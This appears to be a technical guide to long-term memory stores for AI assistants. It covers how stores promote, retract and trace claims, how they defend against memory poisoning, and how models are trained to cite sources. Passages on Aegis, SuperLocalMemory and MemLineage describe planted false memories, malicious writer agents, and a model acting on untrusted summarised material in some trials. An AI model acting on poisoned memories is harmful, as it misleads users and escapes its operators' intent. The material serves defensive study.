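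If a policy requires two sources, the software traces each claim to its original sources. It counts two claims as independent only if both have recognised original sources and share none of them, so copies of the customer's remark would count once.

Before the assistant sends an answer, another step checks each covered statement against the store. The result is "supported", "unknown" or "unavailable", with a flag if the evidence conflicts, is out of date or is something this reader isn't allowed to see. "Unknown" means only that the store lacks support for the claim, so the assistant must not present it as false.

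He and Yu wrote 24 test cases, 19 with a statement that the assistant shouldn't make without qualification and five with a well-supported one. They compared three rules:

| Rule | Unsafe statements released | Supported statements released |
|---|---|---|
| Release anything stored or known to the model | 19 of 19 | 5 of 5 |
| Check source labels | 18 of 19 | 5 of 5 |
| Full check of roles, origins, dates and access | 0 of 19 | 5 of 5 |

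In two of the 19 cases, the full check let the assistant report that the evidence conflicted. It blocked the other 17.

These results show that the software follows its own rules. The tests didn't use a language model, and the software received structured claims with their original sources already listed. A real system would have to extract each claim from the assistant's sentences and trace its origins, and it could make mistakes at either step. He and Yu say they haven't tested the design from end to end.

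### Trusting a claim by its channel

Some systems look for suspicious wording before they store a claim. This can catch hidden instructions, but a plain false statement looks much like a true one. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) measured the difference on Aegis, a memory system that Karunanidhi's company develops.

The test used 120 questions about long chat histories. Karunanidhi added three false statements for each question, 360 in all, which made up about 1.2% of the stored memories. Accuracy fell from 85% to 30%. Aegis's screening had detected 83% of hidden instructions in a separate test, but it blocked none of the 360 false statements.

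Aegis also gives each memory a trust level based on the channel it came through, much like the channel rating in Singh's cap on reliability. It treats conversation with the user as trusted, and web pages, tool output and messages from other agents as untrusted. A writer can give a memory a lower trust level than its own, but not a higher one. When Aegis searches its store, it scores each memory by adding points for trust to points for similarity in meaning.

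With the standard settings, this made no measurable difference, and accuracy was 31.7%. The weights explain why. A trusted memory could beat an untrusted one only if the untrusted one's lead in similarity was below 0.175, and the false statements led by 0.32. Karunanidhi then raised the weight on trust, which increased that margin to 0.544, and tried three situations:

| Situation | Accuracy without trust ranking | Accuracy with the higher weight |
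|---|---|---|
| Only the false statements are untrusted | 30% | 47.5% |
| Harmless material is also untrusted | 31.7% | 70% |
| No false statements, but the needed evidence is untrusted | 85.8% | 4.2% |

The third row shows the drawback of penalizing untrusted memories. Each lost 0.245 points, while even a perfect match in meaning was worth only 0.45. Some trusted memory always scored higher, so the model never received the evidence it needed for any of the 120 questions. It usually declined to answer and rarely invented something. The 70% in the second row is too favorable, because the harmless untrusted material never contained an answer and removing it only reduced clutter.

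Making every answer depend on untrusted evidence is an extreme case. Karunanidhi expects the loss to grow in proportion to the share of useful evidence in untrusted channels, so a store with 10% of its useful evidence there would fail on about 10% of the questions it could otherwise answer. If a support assistant treated customers' remarks as untrusted, the report of a new export limit might never reach the model.

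Karunanidhi proposes limiting how many untrusted memories can enter the prompt, without lowering their scores, but hasn't tested this. The limit would have to be below 20%, because all three false statements in the undefended test entered the prompt and took up only 3 of its 15 places. Even a limit of one place would have let a false statement through, so probation also needs to restrict what the assistant does with a claim after reading it.

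The attacker in these tests never adapted to the defences, and the channel labels were always right. A real attack could do more damage.

### Trusting a claim by its writer

*SuperLocalMemory* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a memory system that several AI agents can share on one computer. The system gives each writer a trust score, which rises with signs of good behaviour and falls with warning signs such as contradictory writes or a sudden burst of activity. A writer with a score below 0.3 can no longer add or delete memories.

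In simulations with 200 operations per agent, honest agents reached a score of about 0.945 and a malicious one fell to 0.048. An agent that behaved well for 100 operations and then wrote contradictory material fell from 0.902 to 0.249, so it lost its access. That result depends on how the system weighs good and bad signals. In the tests, agents start at two-thirds, as if they had already given two good signals and one bad one. If each operation then gave one signal of equal weight, 100 good ones followed by 100 bad ones would leave a score of 0.50, well above the cutoff. (Bhardwaj gives the starting score as 1.0 elsewhere in the paper, with a different formula.)

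The score doesn't affect search results, so a writer scored at 0.31 influences answers as much as one scored at 0.95. A writer's claims also remain in the store after the writer loses access. The store records each claim's writer and the writer's score at the time, so an operator could find that writer's recent claims and quarantine them.

Writer scores also can't detect a false claim that nothing contradicts. A customer could make 20 accurate remarks about billing and then guess wrongly about exports, and the good record would only make the guess look more reliable.

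### Choosing a promotion rule

Promoting a claim when independent sources support it is probably the best general rule, but it can fail when the store has no record that one source copied another. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) lists manufactured corroboration as one way a claim can gain unearned authority. He and Yu's method catches copies that the store has recorded, but two web pages that both copied a third would still look independent if the store had no record of the third.

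A store could also promote claims that nobody has contradicted for, say, 30 days, but many would pass only because nobody had tested them. If no customer exports data in March, the lack of complaints that month is no evidence about the export limit. Age is more useful for removing unused claims, which Copilot does after 28 days.

Successful use supports a claim only if that use would have failed had the claim been false. Suppose the assistant believes the limit is 500 calls an hour and recommends 7.2 seconds between calls, and the customer's export succeeds. It would also have succeeded with a limit of 1,000, so this is no evidence for 500. A sustained export at 3.6 seconds between calls would distinguish the two limits, but it might fail. Promoting claims after any successful use can therefore confirm an overly cautious mistake indefinitely.

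Human review can catch all of these problems if the reviewer has something to check the claim against, but it takes a lot of work. The survey describes one system, VerificAgent, in which people audit candidate memories before the system commits them to a fixed set.

### How much review a busy store needs

Suppose a store receives 1,000 claims a day and has one reviewer, who spends six hours a day on reviews. At two minutes per claim, the reviewer can check 180. Suppose also that 400 of the new claims repeat accepted ones and that software can check another 300 against a live source. Of the remaining 300, the assistant needs 100 for an action or finds that they conflict with an accepted claim. An operator can replace these made-up figures with real ones.

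| What the reviewer checks | Claims a day | Hours needed a day | Backlog after 30 days | Wait for a claim arriving then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every claim | 1,000 | 33 | 24,600 | 137 days |
| Claims that software can't settle | 300 | 10 | 3,600 | 20 days |
| Claims needed for actions or in conflict | 100 | 3.3 | None | Usually under a day |

Reviewing every claim would take about six people. With one reviewer, many claims would go out of date before anyone read them, and the reviewer might start approving them without much thought.

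The last policy leaves 200 claims a day on probation. If the store deletes them after 90 days, it will hold about 18,000 at a time, and answers can use any of them if they state the doubt. The reviewer can check only 80 extra claims a day, so would need nearly two weeks to clear an import that added 1,000 difficult claims at once.

Some of the spare time should go to checking claims the software has already promoted. Checking a random sample of 100 takes a little over three hours and estimates the share of correct claims to within about ten percentage points, which is precise enough to notice a fall like NELL's from 90% to 71%. Sampling each kind of claim separately would also reveal a failure like the one with card games.

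Reviewers can save more time by checking what produces the claims. Carlson and colleagues planned to give NELL 10 to 15 minutes of human attention a day, enough to check about six claims at two minutes each, while NELL was promoting about 3,600 a day. They suggested asking people about the patterns NELL had learned. Rejecting "X are enabled in" as a sign of baked goods would have taken only a few seconds and could have stopped every false claim that depended on it. For the support assistant, reviewers could likewise check a documentation page or extraction prompt that has supplied hundreds of claims before checking those claims one by one.

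## Retracting a claim and everything derived from it

When a reviewer rejects a documentation page or an extraction prompt, the store may already hold hundreds of claims from it and conclusions drawn from them. Suppose an engineer discovers on 12 March that the server response of 5 March came from a test machine with its own export limit. The assistant accepted the limit of 500 because of that response, and for the past week it has recommended waiting 7.2 seconds between calls.

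### Retraction, replacement and erasure

The engineer needs to retract the claim, because its source failed. Replacing a claim with newer information and erasing it at somebody's request are different operations:

| | Retraction | Replacement | Erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason | The claim was wrong or its source failed | The world changed | Somebody asked for the information to go |
| Questions about today | Ignore the claim | Use the newer claim | Ignore the claim |
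| Questions about the past | Ignore it, except to explain what the store held | Use the old claim for its own period | Don't reveal it |
| What the store keeps | The full record, marked as retracted | The full record, with an end date | At most a marker without the content |
| Claims derived from it | Check for other support | Recalculate for today and keep the old results for their period | Remove any that reveal the content |

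An erase function is a poor substitute for a retraction. *LEDGER* files each value under a property, such as the database that a service runs on. When an operator asks it to delete a message, it erases every value recorded so far for each property the message supplied a value for, including values from other sources. That makes sense when a user wants the subject forgotten. But using it to withdraw the customer's remark would also erase the documentation page's figure for the export limit.

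### Working through a retraction

The engineer's work on the test machine could go like this:

1. Find the source that failed and how far the failure extends. The engineer traces the limit of 500 to the server response, and finds that the same machine supplied five other claims.
2. List every claim from that source and quarantine them all, so the assistant stops using them during the repair.
3. Follow the derivation links forward from those claims, then from the claims they lead to, until no new ones turn up.
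4. Check what other support each dependent claim has, then keep it, recalculate it or withdraw it.
5. Reconsider any claims that the withdrawn ones displaced. The documentation page's figure of 1,000 was in dispute only because of the server response, so it returns to being accepted, with a check requested.
6. Find the answers and actions that used the withdrawn claims.
7. Mark the claims as retracted and stop the software from storing them again from the same source.

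The quarantine comes before the repair because the assistant could spread the error further during the rebuild. *MEMOREPAIR* (2026) also sets up a barrier first, then releases a rebuilt item only when the rebuilt items it depends on are ready. Otherwise the assistant might combine a corrected limit with an uncorrected spacing.

*Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents* (Park, 2026) describes Kumiho, a commercial system that follows its dependency links forward and lists the conclusions that may need review. The paper comes from the company that sells Kumiho.

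The engineer can find the affected answers by searching the log of which records entered each prompt. Suppose the server response was in the prompt for 60 answers, and the assistant also changed three customers' export schedules. The schedules need attention first, because they are still running. The harm here is small, because the exports are only slower than necessary. If the assistant had instead recommended 3.6 seconds under a limit of 500, the exports might be failing, and the engineer would need to contact the other customers quickly too. Some may have copied the spacing into their own software, which correcting the store won't update.

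### What truth maintenance systems keep

The truth maintenance system that Jon Doyle described in 1979 automatically checks whether a belief still has support. It stores one or more justifications for each belief. Each justification lists beliefs that must hold for it to work, and it can also list beliefs that must not hold. A belief is "in" if at least one of its justifications works and "out" if none does, so an "out" belief isn't necessarily false.

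In the example, the justification for the 7.2 seconds requires the limit of 500 and the arithmetic. The justification for 1,000 as the current limit requires the documentation page and no server response that contradicts it. When the engineer withdraws the server response, 1,000 automatically becomes the current limit again.

Johan de Kleer's assumption-based system of 1986 stores, for each belief, the smallest sets of assumptions that are enough to derive it. The 7.2-second figure would have two sets, one containing the customer's remark and the arithmetic, the other containing the server response and the arithmetic. To withdraw an assumption, the system ignores every set that contains it, and it stops holding any belief that has no sets left. The system also records combinations of assumptions that contradict each other. An engineer can compare situations without changing the store, for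 example by checking which beliefs would remain if the documentation page were wrong too.

Build systems, which recompile only the parts of a program that a change affects, work on the same principle, according to *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026). All these systems have reliable dependency links. *PACMI* (2026), a design for withdrawing outdated memories, applies the principle to AI agents and uses a language model to judge how new evidence bears on old memories. In its benchmark, however, people supplied the dependency links by hand, so the results don't show how well it would work if a model had to find the links in ordinary text.

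### Writing support as a formula

In 2007, Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen introduced a compact notation for such support in databases. They label each piece of evidence with a letter and combine the letters into a formula called a provenance polynomial. Adding two letters means that either piece of evidence is enough for the conclusion, and multiplying them means that both are needed.

Let *u* be the customer's remark, *s* the server response and *a* the arithmetic. The support for the 7.2 seconds is then:

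> (u + s) × a

Setting the withdrawn letters to 0 and the others to 1 tests a withdrawal. If the result is 0, the claim has lost its support. Otherwise, the result is the number of remaining ways to derive it.

| Withdrawn | Calculation | What happens to the 7.2 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1 + 1) × 1 = 2 | It stays |
| The remark | (0 + 1) × 1 = 1 | It stays |
| The server response | (1 + 0) × 1 = 1 | It goes back on probation |
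| The remark and the server response | (0 + 0) × 1 = 0 | The software withdraws it |
| The arithmetic | (1 + 1) × 0 = 0 | The software withdraws it, but the limit stays |

The formula shows whether any support remains but not how strong it is. Its value is 1 after withdrawing either source, although the server response is much better evidence than the customer's guess. The system therefore has to recalculate the confidence and apply its promotion rule, which puts the spacing back on probation when only the guess is left.

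Using letters for original sources also prevents copies from supporting a claim after its source is retracted. If a support ticket quotes the customer's chat, both entries get the letter *u* and their combined support is *u + u*, so setting *u* to 0 removes both.

*MemCut* (2026) includes a more complicated case. A user asks an assistant to forget that their company hired a firm owned by the wife of its chief financial officer. The stored conversations never need to state this in one place. The fact follows from four links, about the hiring, the ownership, the marriage and the officer's identity, and each link has two messages that support it:

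> (e1 + e2) × (e3 + e4) × (e5 + e6) × (e7 + e8)

Deleting both messages for any one link breaks the chain. Deleting one message from each of two links leaves the fact intact, and the cleanup model did this when it could choose from the 20 messages most similar to the request. With 30, it could choose both messages for the hiring but selected only one. It didn't break a link until it had 50 to choose from. The eight messages ranked between 3rd and 141st in similarity because their wording had little in common with the request. This is only one case, but it shows why an operator shouldn't rely on a text search to find the support for a claim.

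Writing out every combination can take a lot of storage and computation. The formula above contains 16 sets of assumptions, and a claim with 20 such links would have more than a million. A store can avoid this by keeping each claim's direct links and calculating the effect of a withdrawal only when somebody needs it.

### When a conclusion comes back as evidence

Suppose the store contains the note "Space export calls 7.2 seconds apart", which was derived from the export limit. A model later reads the note while updating the store's claims about that limit. It divides 3,600 by 7.2, gets 500, and records the note as new evidence for the limit, so the two claims now support each other.

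If the engineer then withdraws both the remark and the server response, it isn't enough to check whether each claim still has an active claim supporting it. The limit and the spacing support each other, so both stay in the store with no outside evidence. NELL, the web-reading program, had a similar problem when its mistaken beliefs produced examples that seemed to confirm them.

Doyle's system rules out circular support. In a claim store, software can do the same by starting from the evidence instead of from the claims:

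1. Treat every derived claim as unsupported.
2. Mark the original evidence that nobody has withdrawn as supported.
3. Mark a derived claim as supported if everything in at least one of its justifications is already marked.
4. Repeat the third step until nothing changes.

Once the remark and the server response are removed, no claim about 500 gets a first mark, so the limit and the spacing are both retracted. If the remark remained, it would support the limit, and the limit would support the spacing.

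This works only if the store has a link from the spacing to the new evidence. If a customer repeats the assistant's recommendation in another chat, that link is missing because the recommendation came back from outside the store. *LEDGER* avoids part of the problem by never letting the assistant's own messages set or change a stored value. This rule caused few failures in its main test. LEDGER answered 47 of 512 questions incorrectly or not at all, and only two of those failures came from holding back a guess by the assistant. But such a strict rule would also keep the 7.2 seconds out of the store, so it suits a store of plain facts better than one that has to keep useful conclusions.

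### When a model did the deriving

The spacing is easy to repair because it can be recalculated from the limit with one division. A summary written by a language model has no such formula. Suppose the assistant used forty claims to write a guide to exports, and the engineer has to retract one of them.

Multiplying the 40 claims invalidates the guide as soon as any one of them is retracted, so the store would lose useful text based on 39 good claims. Adding them keeps the guide valid until all 40 are retracted, so the error would stay in it. The engineer therefore has to choose between withdrawing the whole guide and having a model rebuild it from the remaining 39 claims.

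Rebuilding the guide is usually better if the 39 claims are still in the store and the old guide stays in quarantine until the new one is ready. The model should write from the claims rather than edit the old text, because the retracted limit may have shaped sentences that don't mention the number 500, such as "Run large exports overnight". Editing would also add another round of rewriting, which can introduce new errors.

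Linking each sentence to only the claims behind it can reduce the work of a retraction. The software can then remove the affected sentences immediately and rebuild the rest later. A reviewer should still check the conclusions, since they may draw on claims they don't cite.

A model can also rebuild something incorrectly. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MemShift*, measured how often a memory notices a change and how often it then produces the right new value. They generated a year of records for invented people and had models derive 48 items for each person. Six of the items came from rules, such as counting someone as an important contact after a certain number of meetings within a certain period. The overall accuracy on changed items is:

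> (1 − m) × r + m × a

Here *m* is the share of changes the memory misses, *r* is its accuracy when it detects a change and rebuilds the item, and *a* is its accuracy when it misses the change. In one comparison, the researchers changed half of the rules. A memory that detected none of the changes got 7.5% of the changed items right. Another detected nearly every change and had the model derive the items again, but it got 6.7% right because the model's new answers were almost always wrong.

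None of the four open-weight models correctly rebuilt more than 25% of the changed rule-based items, while ordinary code that applied the rules exactly got at least 91% right. Xu and colleagues used the same code logic to produce the correct answers, so the code's score is a ceiling that a developer shouldn't expect to reach. The models were also fairly small and received at most 6,000 tokens of selected records. A stronger Claude model that received every relevant record came close to the exact results. The models closed most of the gap when they wrote programs to calculate the items instead of working them out in text.

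A store should keep the calculation behind a derived value whenever there is one. If the record for the spacing contains "3,600 divided by the limit", ordinary code can change the spacing from 7.2 to 3.6 when the limit is corrected from 500 to 1,000, without calling a model.

In the same tests, derivation links based on the records that the model cited caught every change to a rule, but missed new records that should have affected existing items. If the production server confirms a limit of 1,000 tomorrow, nothing links that response to the old guide, so the software also has to search for existing claims on the same subject. Rebuilding everything whenever any source changes would solve this, but in the tests that policy also rebuilt over 99% of the items that hadn't changed.

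### Which records count as parents

The software can record which claims were in the prompt when a model wrote something, but not which of them influenced the text. In *MemLineage*, Ouyang and Hou (2026) tested several ways to handle this. Their system is meant to stop an agent from taking sensitive actions, such as sending money, based on untrusted material that a model has rewritten in its own words. An engineer could use the same links to trace what was derived from a failed source.

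MemLineage signs each memory so that others can verify who wrote it, and links it to its parent memories. Each link has a weight between 0 and 1 that represents how much the parent influenced the new memory. The new memory gets the lowest trust level among the parents whose weight is above a threshold. The software still allows ordinary use of an untrusted memory but blocks sensitive actions that depend on it.

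The simplest method gives a weight of 1 to everything in the prompt. It includes every recorded parent, along with many that had no influence. Another method asks a second model to estimate the weights, which can lose the trail over several rewrites. Ouyang and Hou simulated weights that began at 0.9 and fell by 30% with each step:

| Step | Weight | Above a threshold of 0.3? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | Yes |
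| 2 | 0.63 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.44 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.31 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.22 | No |

At the fifth step, the memory has no parent above the threshold, so the system treats it as trusted, even though it descends from an untrusted source. The system also trusts memories with no recorded parents. A stricter setting blocks sensitive actions based on memories without parents, but in tests it also blocked one of four harmless tasks, one where the user had written a reminder directly.

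For retraction, it makes sense to link everything in the prompt and use the estimated weights only to decide what to review first. A missing link can leave an error in use, which is worse than one unnecessary check. MemLineage also appears to set each memory's trust level when it writes the memory. If a source seemed trustworthy then but fails later, like the test machine, the system would have to recalculate trust for everything derived from it.

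In simulations of three kinds of attack, signatures alone stopped one and MemLineage stopped all three. The outcomes were scripted, so the simulations show that the rules work as designed but not how often they would work in practice. In a more informative test, a live model summarised an untrusted document in one session and used the summary in another. Without protection, GPT-5.3-Codex took the unwanted action in 5 of 20 trials. With MemLineage it did so in none, but the 95% confidence interval for that rate extends to 16%.

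### Conflicts and claims that return

Withdrawing a claim can reopen a disagreement that the claim had settled. If the server response is withdrawn, the store is left with 1,000 from the documentation page and 500 from the customer's remark, and it needs a rule for what to show the assistant.

*StateFuse* (Li and Luo, 2026) describes a memory for teams of agents that keep separate copies and merge them later. The memory never edits a claim, so a retraction is a new entry, and the software uses the full list of entries to work out which claims are still active. If the remaining claims disagree, it reports the conflict. The two figures for the export limit would therefore reappear as a conflict as soon as the engineer retracted the server response. The retraction doesn't spread to derived claims, though, so the 7.2 seconds would stay active unless another part of the system withdrew it.

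Reporting conflicts didn't make answers more accurate. On 282 benchmark questions with conflicting facts, StateFuse and a store that kept only the latest value both scored 97.5%, largely because the latest fact was usually correct. When Li and Luo set StateFuse to decline to answer when conflicts were close, accuracy fell to 64.9% and the share of wrong answers was 2.1%. Assuming StateFuse had answered every question before the change, this prevented about one wrong answer and lost 92 correct ones.

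Visible conflicts were more useful when an agent could check them. In invented tasks where every method was allowed the same number of checks, the methods that showed the conflict succeeded every time. The method that kept a single value succeeded in 60% of tasks and acted confidently on a wrong value in the other 40%. A plain list of the competing values did as well as StateFuse.

*LEDGER* instead resolves conflicts with fixed rules. A new value replaces the current one only if its source is at least as trusted. Otherwise, the new value is filed as disputed and isn't shown to the model. LEDGER correctly answered 62 of 67 questions where a less trusted source had contradicted the right value, compared with 31 for a model that received the entire history. But LEDGER ranks users equal to tool results and above documents, on the assumption that users know their own projects. In the support example,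 a customer's guess would replace the documentation page unless a developer ranked customers lower.

A retracted claim can also return when another copy of the store, or a second reading of the same chat, supplies it again. StateFuse lets an operator retract one record by its ID, or retract by meaning, which covers every claim with the same subject and value. In tests where the original ID wasn't available, retracting by meaning always recovered the correct value, and retracting by ID failed. Retracted claims stayed out in 100% of cases when retracted by meaning and 76.9% when retracted by ID.

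Retracting by meaning also suppresses matching claims that arrive later. If the engineer retracts "The export limit is 500" in March and the company lowers the limit to 500 in June, the store will ignore the true claim. An engineer who has lost confidence in a source should therefore retract only the claims from that source. If the statement was false, the retraction should specify the period in which it was false. LEDGER similarly stops the software from reading the old messages again after a deletion, but accepts the same value if the user states it later.

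### An acceptance test

A developer can test retraction by planting errors and then withdrawing their sources. Each error should have an invented value that appears nowhere else, such as an export limit of 437 per hour for a made-up product. If 437 turns up later, it must have come from the planted source. The test should also look for values derived from 437, such as a recommended spacing of 8.2 seconds between exports, because a search for the original number would miss them.

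The errors should cover the difficult cases. Some should be combined with other claims in summaries, and some should return as evidence for themselves. The developer should also plant some claims that have a second, independent source, because those should survive the withdrawal of the first. After the assistant has had time to consolidate the material and answer questions, the developer copies the store and withdraws the sources from one copy only.

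| Measure | What to count |
|---|---|
| Removed | Planted errors and dependent claims that are no longer active, as a share of those that should go |
| Wrongly removed | Questions about other claims that only the untouched copy still answers correctly |
| Left in the prompt | Planted errors that still reach the model, directly or through a derived value |
| Left in answers | Planted errors that still affect what the assistant tells a user |

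The untouched copy shows whether the system ever learned the error. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, made the same comparison in a benchmark with 135 requests to forget something. Each conversation had a second version in which small talk replaced the request. LangMem, running on a small Qwen model, could answer only 21.9% of the questions about the target facts in the version without a request. Without that comparison, it would have seemed to forget most of them on request.

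No system in the benchmark fully handled more than two of the 135 requests (1.5%). To pass, a system had to forget the target, avoid revealing it when asked indirectly, keep unrelated facts and still be able to learn similar ones. Some systems deleted too much. With GPT-5.6 Luna, LangMem removed details nobody had asked it to forget, including a street address. Most systems, however, never treated the request as an instruction to delete, because it arrived as an ordinary chat message. An operator who retracts records by ID avoids that problem, so the results are better evidence about asking a chatbot to forget than about a dedicated retraction function.

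*LEDGER* is a better model for an operator's test, because its developers examined both the material sent to the model and the final answer. Their main test had 512 questions about invented coding projects, and the deletion requests described the fact without identifying the original message:

| System | Correct answers | Questions where a deleted value reached the model | Questions where it reached the answer |
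|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the prompt | 82.1% | 46 | 4 |
| Search over the raw history | 74.8% | 39 | 0 |
| Mem0 | 66.8% | 18 | 17 |
| LEDGER | 90.9% | 0 | 0 |
| LEDGER with raw messages as a fallback | 94.3% | 0 | 0 |

Searching the raw history gave the model deleted values 39 times, but the answers alone did not reveal this problem. The comparison favours LEDGER, because its developers wrote the test around LEDGER's ranking of sources, and the tested versions of the other systems could delete only by message ID. On new histories from the same generator, the version with the fallback scored 91.1% and the full history 83.3%.

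The developers also saved each store, loaded it into a fresh copy of the software and continued. All 1,379 questions in that test produced the same results as a run without restarts. In another test, they replaced the model that extracts and looks up facts halfway through. Accuracy in the second half was 95.4%, compared with 92% when they used the old model throughout and 95.7% when they used the new one throughout. They changed models only once, within one model family, and didn't test a crash while the software was saving.

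A developer should repeat the checks for planted errors after each of these events. A new model may give a property a different name, so an old retraction may no longer match it. LEDGER's deletions don't reach earlier backups, cached responses or logs, so restoring a backup from before a retraction could bring the error back. The checks should cover the whole assistant as well as the store. In *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026), researchers trained two models to forget certain material, using three methods on each. Five of the six resulting models gave better answers about that material when they had access to stored memory.

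A clean result means more when more errors are planted. If 6% of withdrawn errors still affected answers, a test with 50 planted errors would have a nearly 5% chance of finding none that did. A clean result with 50 errors therefore doesn't rule out a true rate of about 6% at 95% confidence.

| Planted errors, none found afterwards | Highest true rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
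| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

These figures assume the trials are independent. Asking five questions about each of 10 errors is closer to 10 trials than to 50, because one missing link can affect all five answers. Software can generate the errors and search for their values, so testing 300 errors shouldn't take much more human work than testing 50.

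## Training a model to name the sources of what it has learned

Retraction in a store depends on links between separate records. A company may also train accepted claims into its assistant's model, which has no separate records to link. Suppose the software company did this on 8 March, when its store listed an export limit of 500 as accepted. The engineer retracts that claim on 12 March, but the model may still answer 500 from its training when its prompt contains no information about exports. It would help if the model could name the document it learned the limit from.

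### Why ordinary training keeps no index of sources

Training software gives a model text, has it predict each next token, and adjusts the weights to make the correct token more likely. The documentation page, the customer's chat and the server response would each adjust many of the same weights, as would every other document about exports. The software keeps only the final weights. A list of which document changed which weight wouldn't help much anyway, because nearly every document changes many weights slightly.

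Training also doesn't reward the model for remembering a source. The model scores well if it continues "The export limit is" with the number in the text, whether or not it could name the page. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of data provenance, notes that linking source data to outputs is not a focus in the design of current models.

Ordinary models can still produce citations, because their training text is full of references, but many are wrong. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) mentions studies from 2023 and 2024 in which models invented 86% or more of their references. Newer models vary a lot. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano invented the fewest references, but they also gave far fewer references per answer, possibly because their developers had tuned them to cite only when confidence was high.

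A model can know a fact without being able to name its source. When Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 about scientific papers, its answers scored 93 out of 100 for accuracy and its citations scored zero. Searching for a supporting document afterwards only partly solves the problem. *Training LLMs Cite Pretraining* (2025) points out that a search can't find support for what a model has stored in its weights if that knowledge is missing from the collection being searched.

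### Putting identifiers into the training text

The main alternative is to train the model to cite, in two stages. The developer first inserts an identifier, which can be a name or a code, into the text of each document and continues training an existing model on these documents. In the second stage, the developer tunes the model on sample questions, each with an answer and the identifier of a document that supports it. The samples cover only some of the documents, in the hope that the model will learn to cite the rest.

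For the support assistant, the first stage might include "The export limit is 500 requests an hour", followed by the identifier "Server response, 5 March". The second stage might use a question about invoices, with the billing policy as the source. A customer's question about exports would then test whether the model can combine what it learned in both stages, by stating the limit and naming the server response as its source.

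The tuning raises the product of two probabilities, where the vertical bar means "given":

> P(answer | question) × P(identifier | question, answer)

The model produces the answer first and then a document identifier that fits the question and the answer. The formula does not measure whether that document caused the model to give that answer.

### The first test

In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) report what they believe was the first test of this idea. They used TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, and 100,000 synthetic documents. Each document mixed short facts about two to four invented people, such as where they had studied or worked. The document's identifier joined the first three letters of each person's last name, as in "bro-goo-aus-joh". Half of the documents supplied the questions for tuning,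 and the other half those for the main test.

The researchers compared four placements of the identifier:

| Placement | Citations in the main test | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 80.9% of answers correct |
| Once, at the start | Poor | Much less accurate answers |
| Once, at the end | Poor | Little effect on answers |
| After every sentence | 47.3% correct on the first choice | 88.8% of answers correct; about 80% more training tokens |

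The 47.3% covers only the questions that the model answered correctly, which were 88.8% of the total. The model therefore gave both a correct answer and the correct source for about 42% of all questions.

Khalifa and colleagues suspect that a single identifier failed because the training didn't match the later task. Putting the identifier at the end trains the model to produce it after a whole document, but a question supplies only one fact. Putting it at the start trains the model to recall facts after seeing the identifier, which isn't there when somebody asks a question. Repeating it after every sentence trains the model to produce it after individual facts.

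The researchers were able to keep a single identifier at the end by tuning the model to give its answer, write out the rest of the document, and then name the source. This matched the training conditions and produced reasonable citations, with less damage to the model's general command of English than repetition caused. But the model has to recite part of a document for every citation, which would be slow with a long documentation page.

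The identifiers contained parts of people's names, so the model might have been guessing them from the questions. Khalifa and colleagues compared 352,000 pairs of questions about different people with the same last name, and the model's ten most likely identifiers for each question in a pair hardly overlapped. With random eight-digit identifiers, which contain no such clue, the model still cited the correct source 39.8% of the time. Most of its ability to cite sources therefore probably came from recall.

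The test was much simpler than a company's records because each fact appeared in only one document. In the company's records, the export limit of 500 appears in both a chat and a server response, and a documentation page contradicts it. The test documents were also short, and those with more facts were harder to cite.

Developers who try the recipe also have to check how their software packs training text. It usually joins several documents into one sequence to make full use of the processors, which lets the model associate one document's identifier with facts from the previous document. In early trials this severely damaged the citations, so the researchers blocked the model from using text from one document while processing another.

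### Real documents need practice in both directions

Huang and colleagues tried the recipe on about 390 million tokens of text from Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and a set of invented documents that no earlier model could have learned. They used titles as identifiers because a small model trained on scientific papers matched a paper to its title 53.3% of the time, but to a structured number only 2% of the time.

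The table shows citation precision, the share of citations that were correct, for versions of a Qwen model with 7 billion weights. All versions received the same kind of tuning.

| Training before tuning | Wikipedia | Web pages | Scientific papers | Invented documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 5.9% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Title after each chunk of text | 24.1% | 8.9% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Title after each fact | 20.5% | 11.2% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
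| Source to fact | 26.7% | 18.6% | 23.6% | 12.6% |
| Fact to source | 31.4% | 28.0% | 30.8% | 21.6% |
| Both directions | 30.9% | 29.3% | 32.6% | 24.4% |

Appending titles barely worked on the papers and the invented documents. The model had learned to produce a title after the exact words of a text, while the questions required it to paraphrase or combine facts. Repeating the title after each fact, which had worked on Khalifa and colleagues' uniform sentences, made almost no difference. The Wikipedia results look better partly because an article's title is usually the name of its subject, which a model can often guess.

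The improvement came from extra practice text written by other language models. For practice from source to fact, a model wrote questions that named a document, such as "What does the server response of 5 March give as the export limit?", and answered them from that document's text. For practice from fact to source, it took related passages from two to four documents, wrote a question that required several of them, and answered it with a document title after each statement. Training in both directions helped most on three of the four collections.

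This practice text was about 2.75 billion tokens, seven times the length of the original documents. The longest training run took 320 hours of processor time on Nvidia's H200 chips, compared with 43 hours when the researchers only appended titles. The extra training also improved the answers, but the model still answered only 31.9% of the questions about the invented documents correctly. A Llama model with 8 billion weights was better at citing, with a precision of 39.3% on the papers and 36.2% on the invented documents.

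The practice text can also introduce errors and attach a source to them. One example in the paper dates the television series *Alias Smith and Jones*, which began in 1971, to the 1950s and cites an article about one of its directors. A model trained on this text could learn both the wrong date and a citation for it. The practice text would count as a set of derived claims in this example's store, so a developer should link each piece to its original document and check a sample before training.

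### Recalling a title is easier than using it

A developer might test such a model by giving it a document and asking for the title. That test can be very misleading. Huang and colleagues trained separate 7-billion-weight models on the invented documents alone and measured how often the correct title was the model's first choice:

| What the model received | Title after each chunk | The same, with more repetition | Both directions |
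|---|---|---|---|
| The whole document | 27.0% | 74.6% | 95.2% |
| Part of the document | 5.8% | 10.6% | 72.8% |
| A question and the correct answer | 8.6% | 6.6% | 66.4% |
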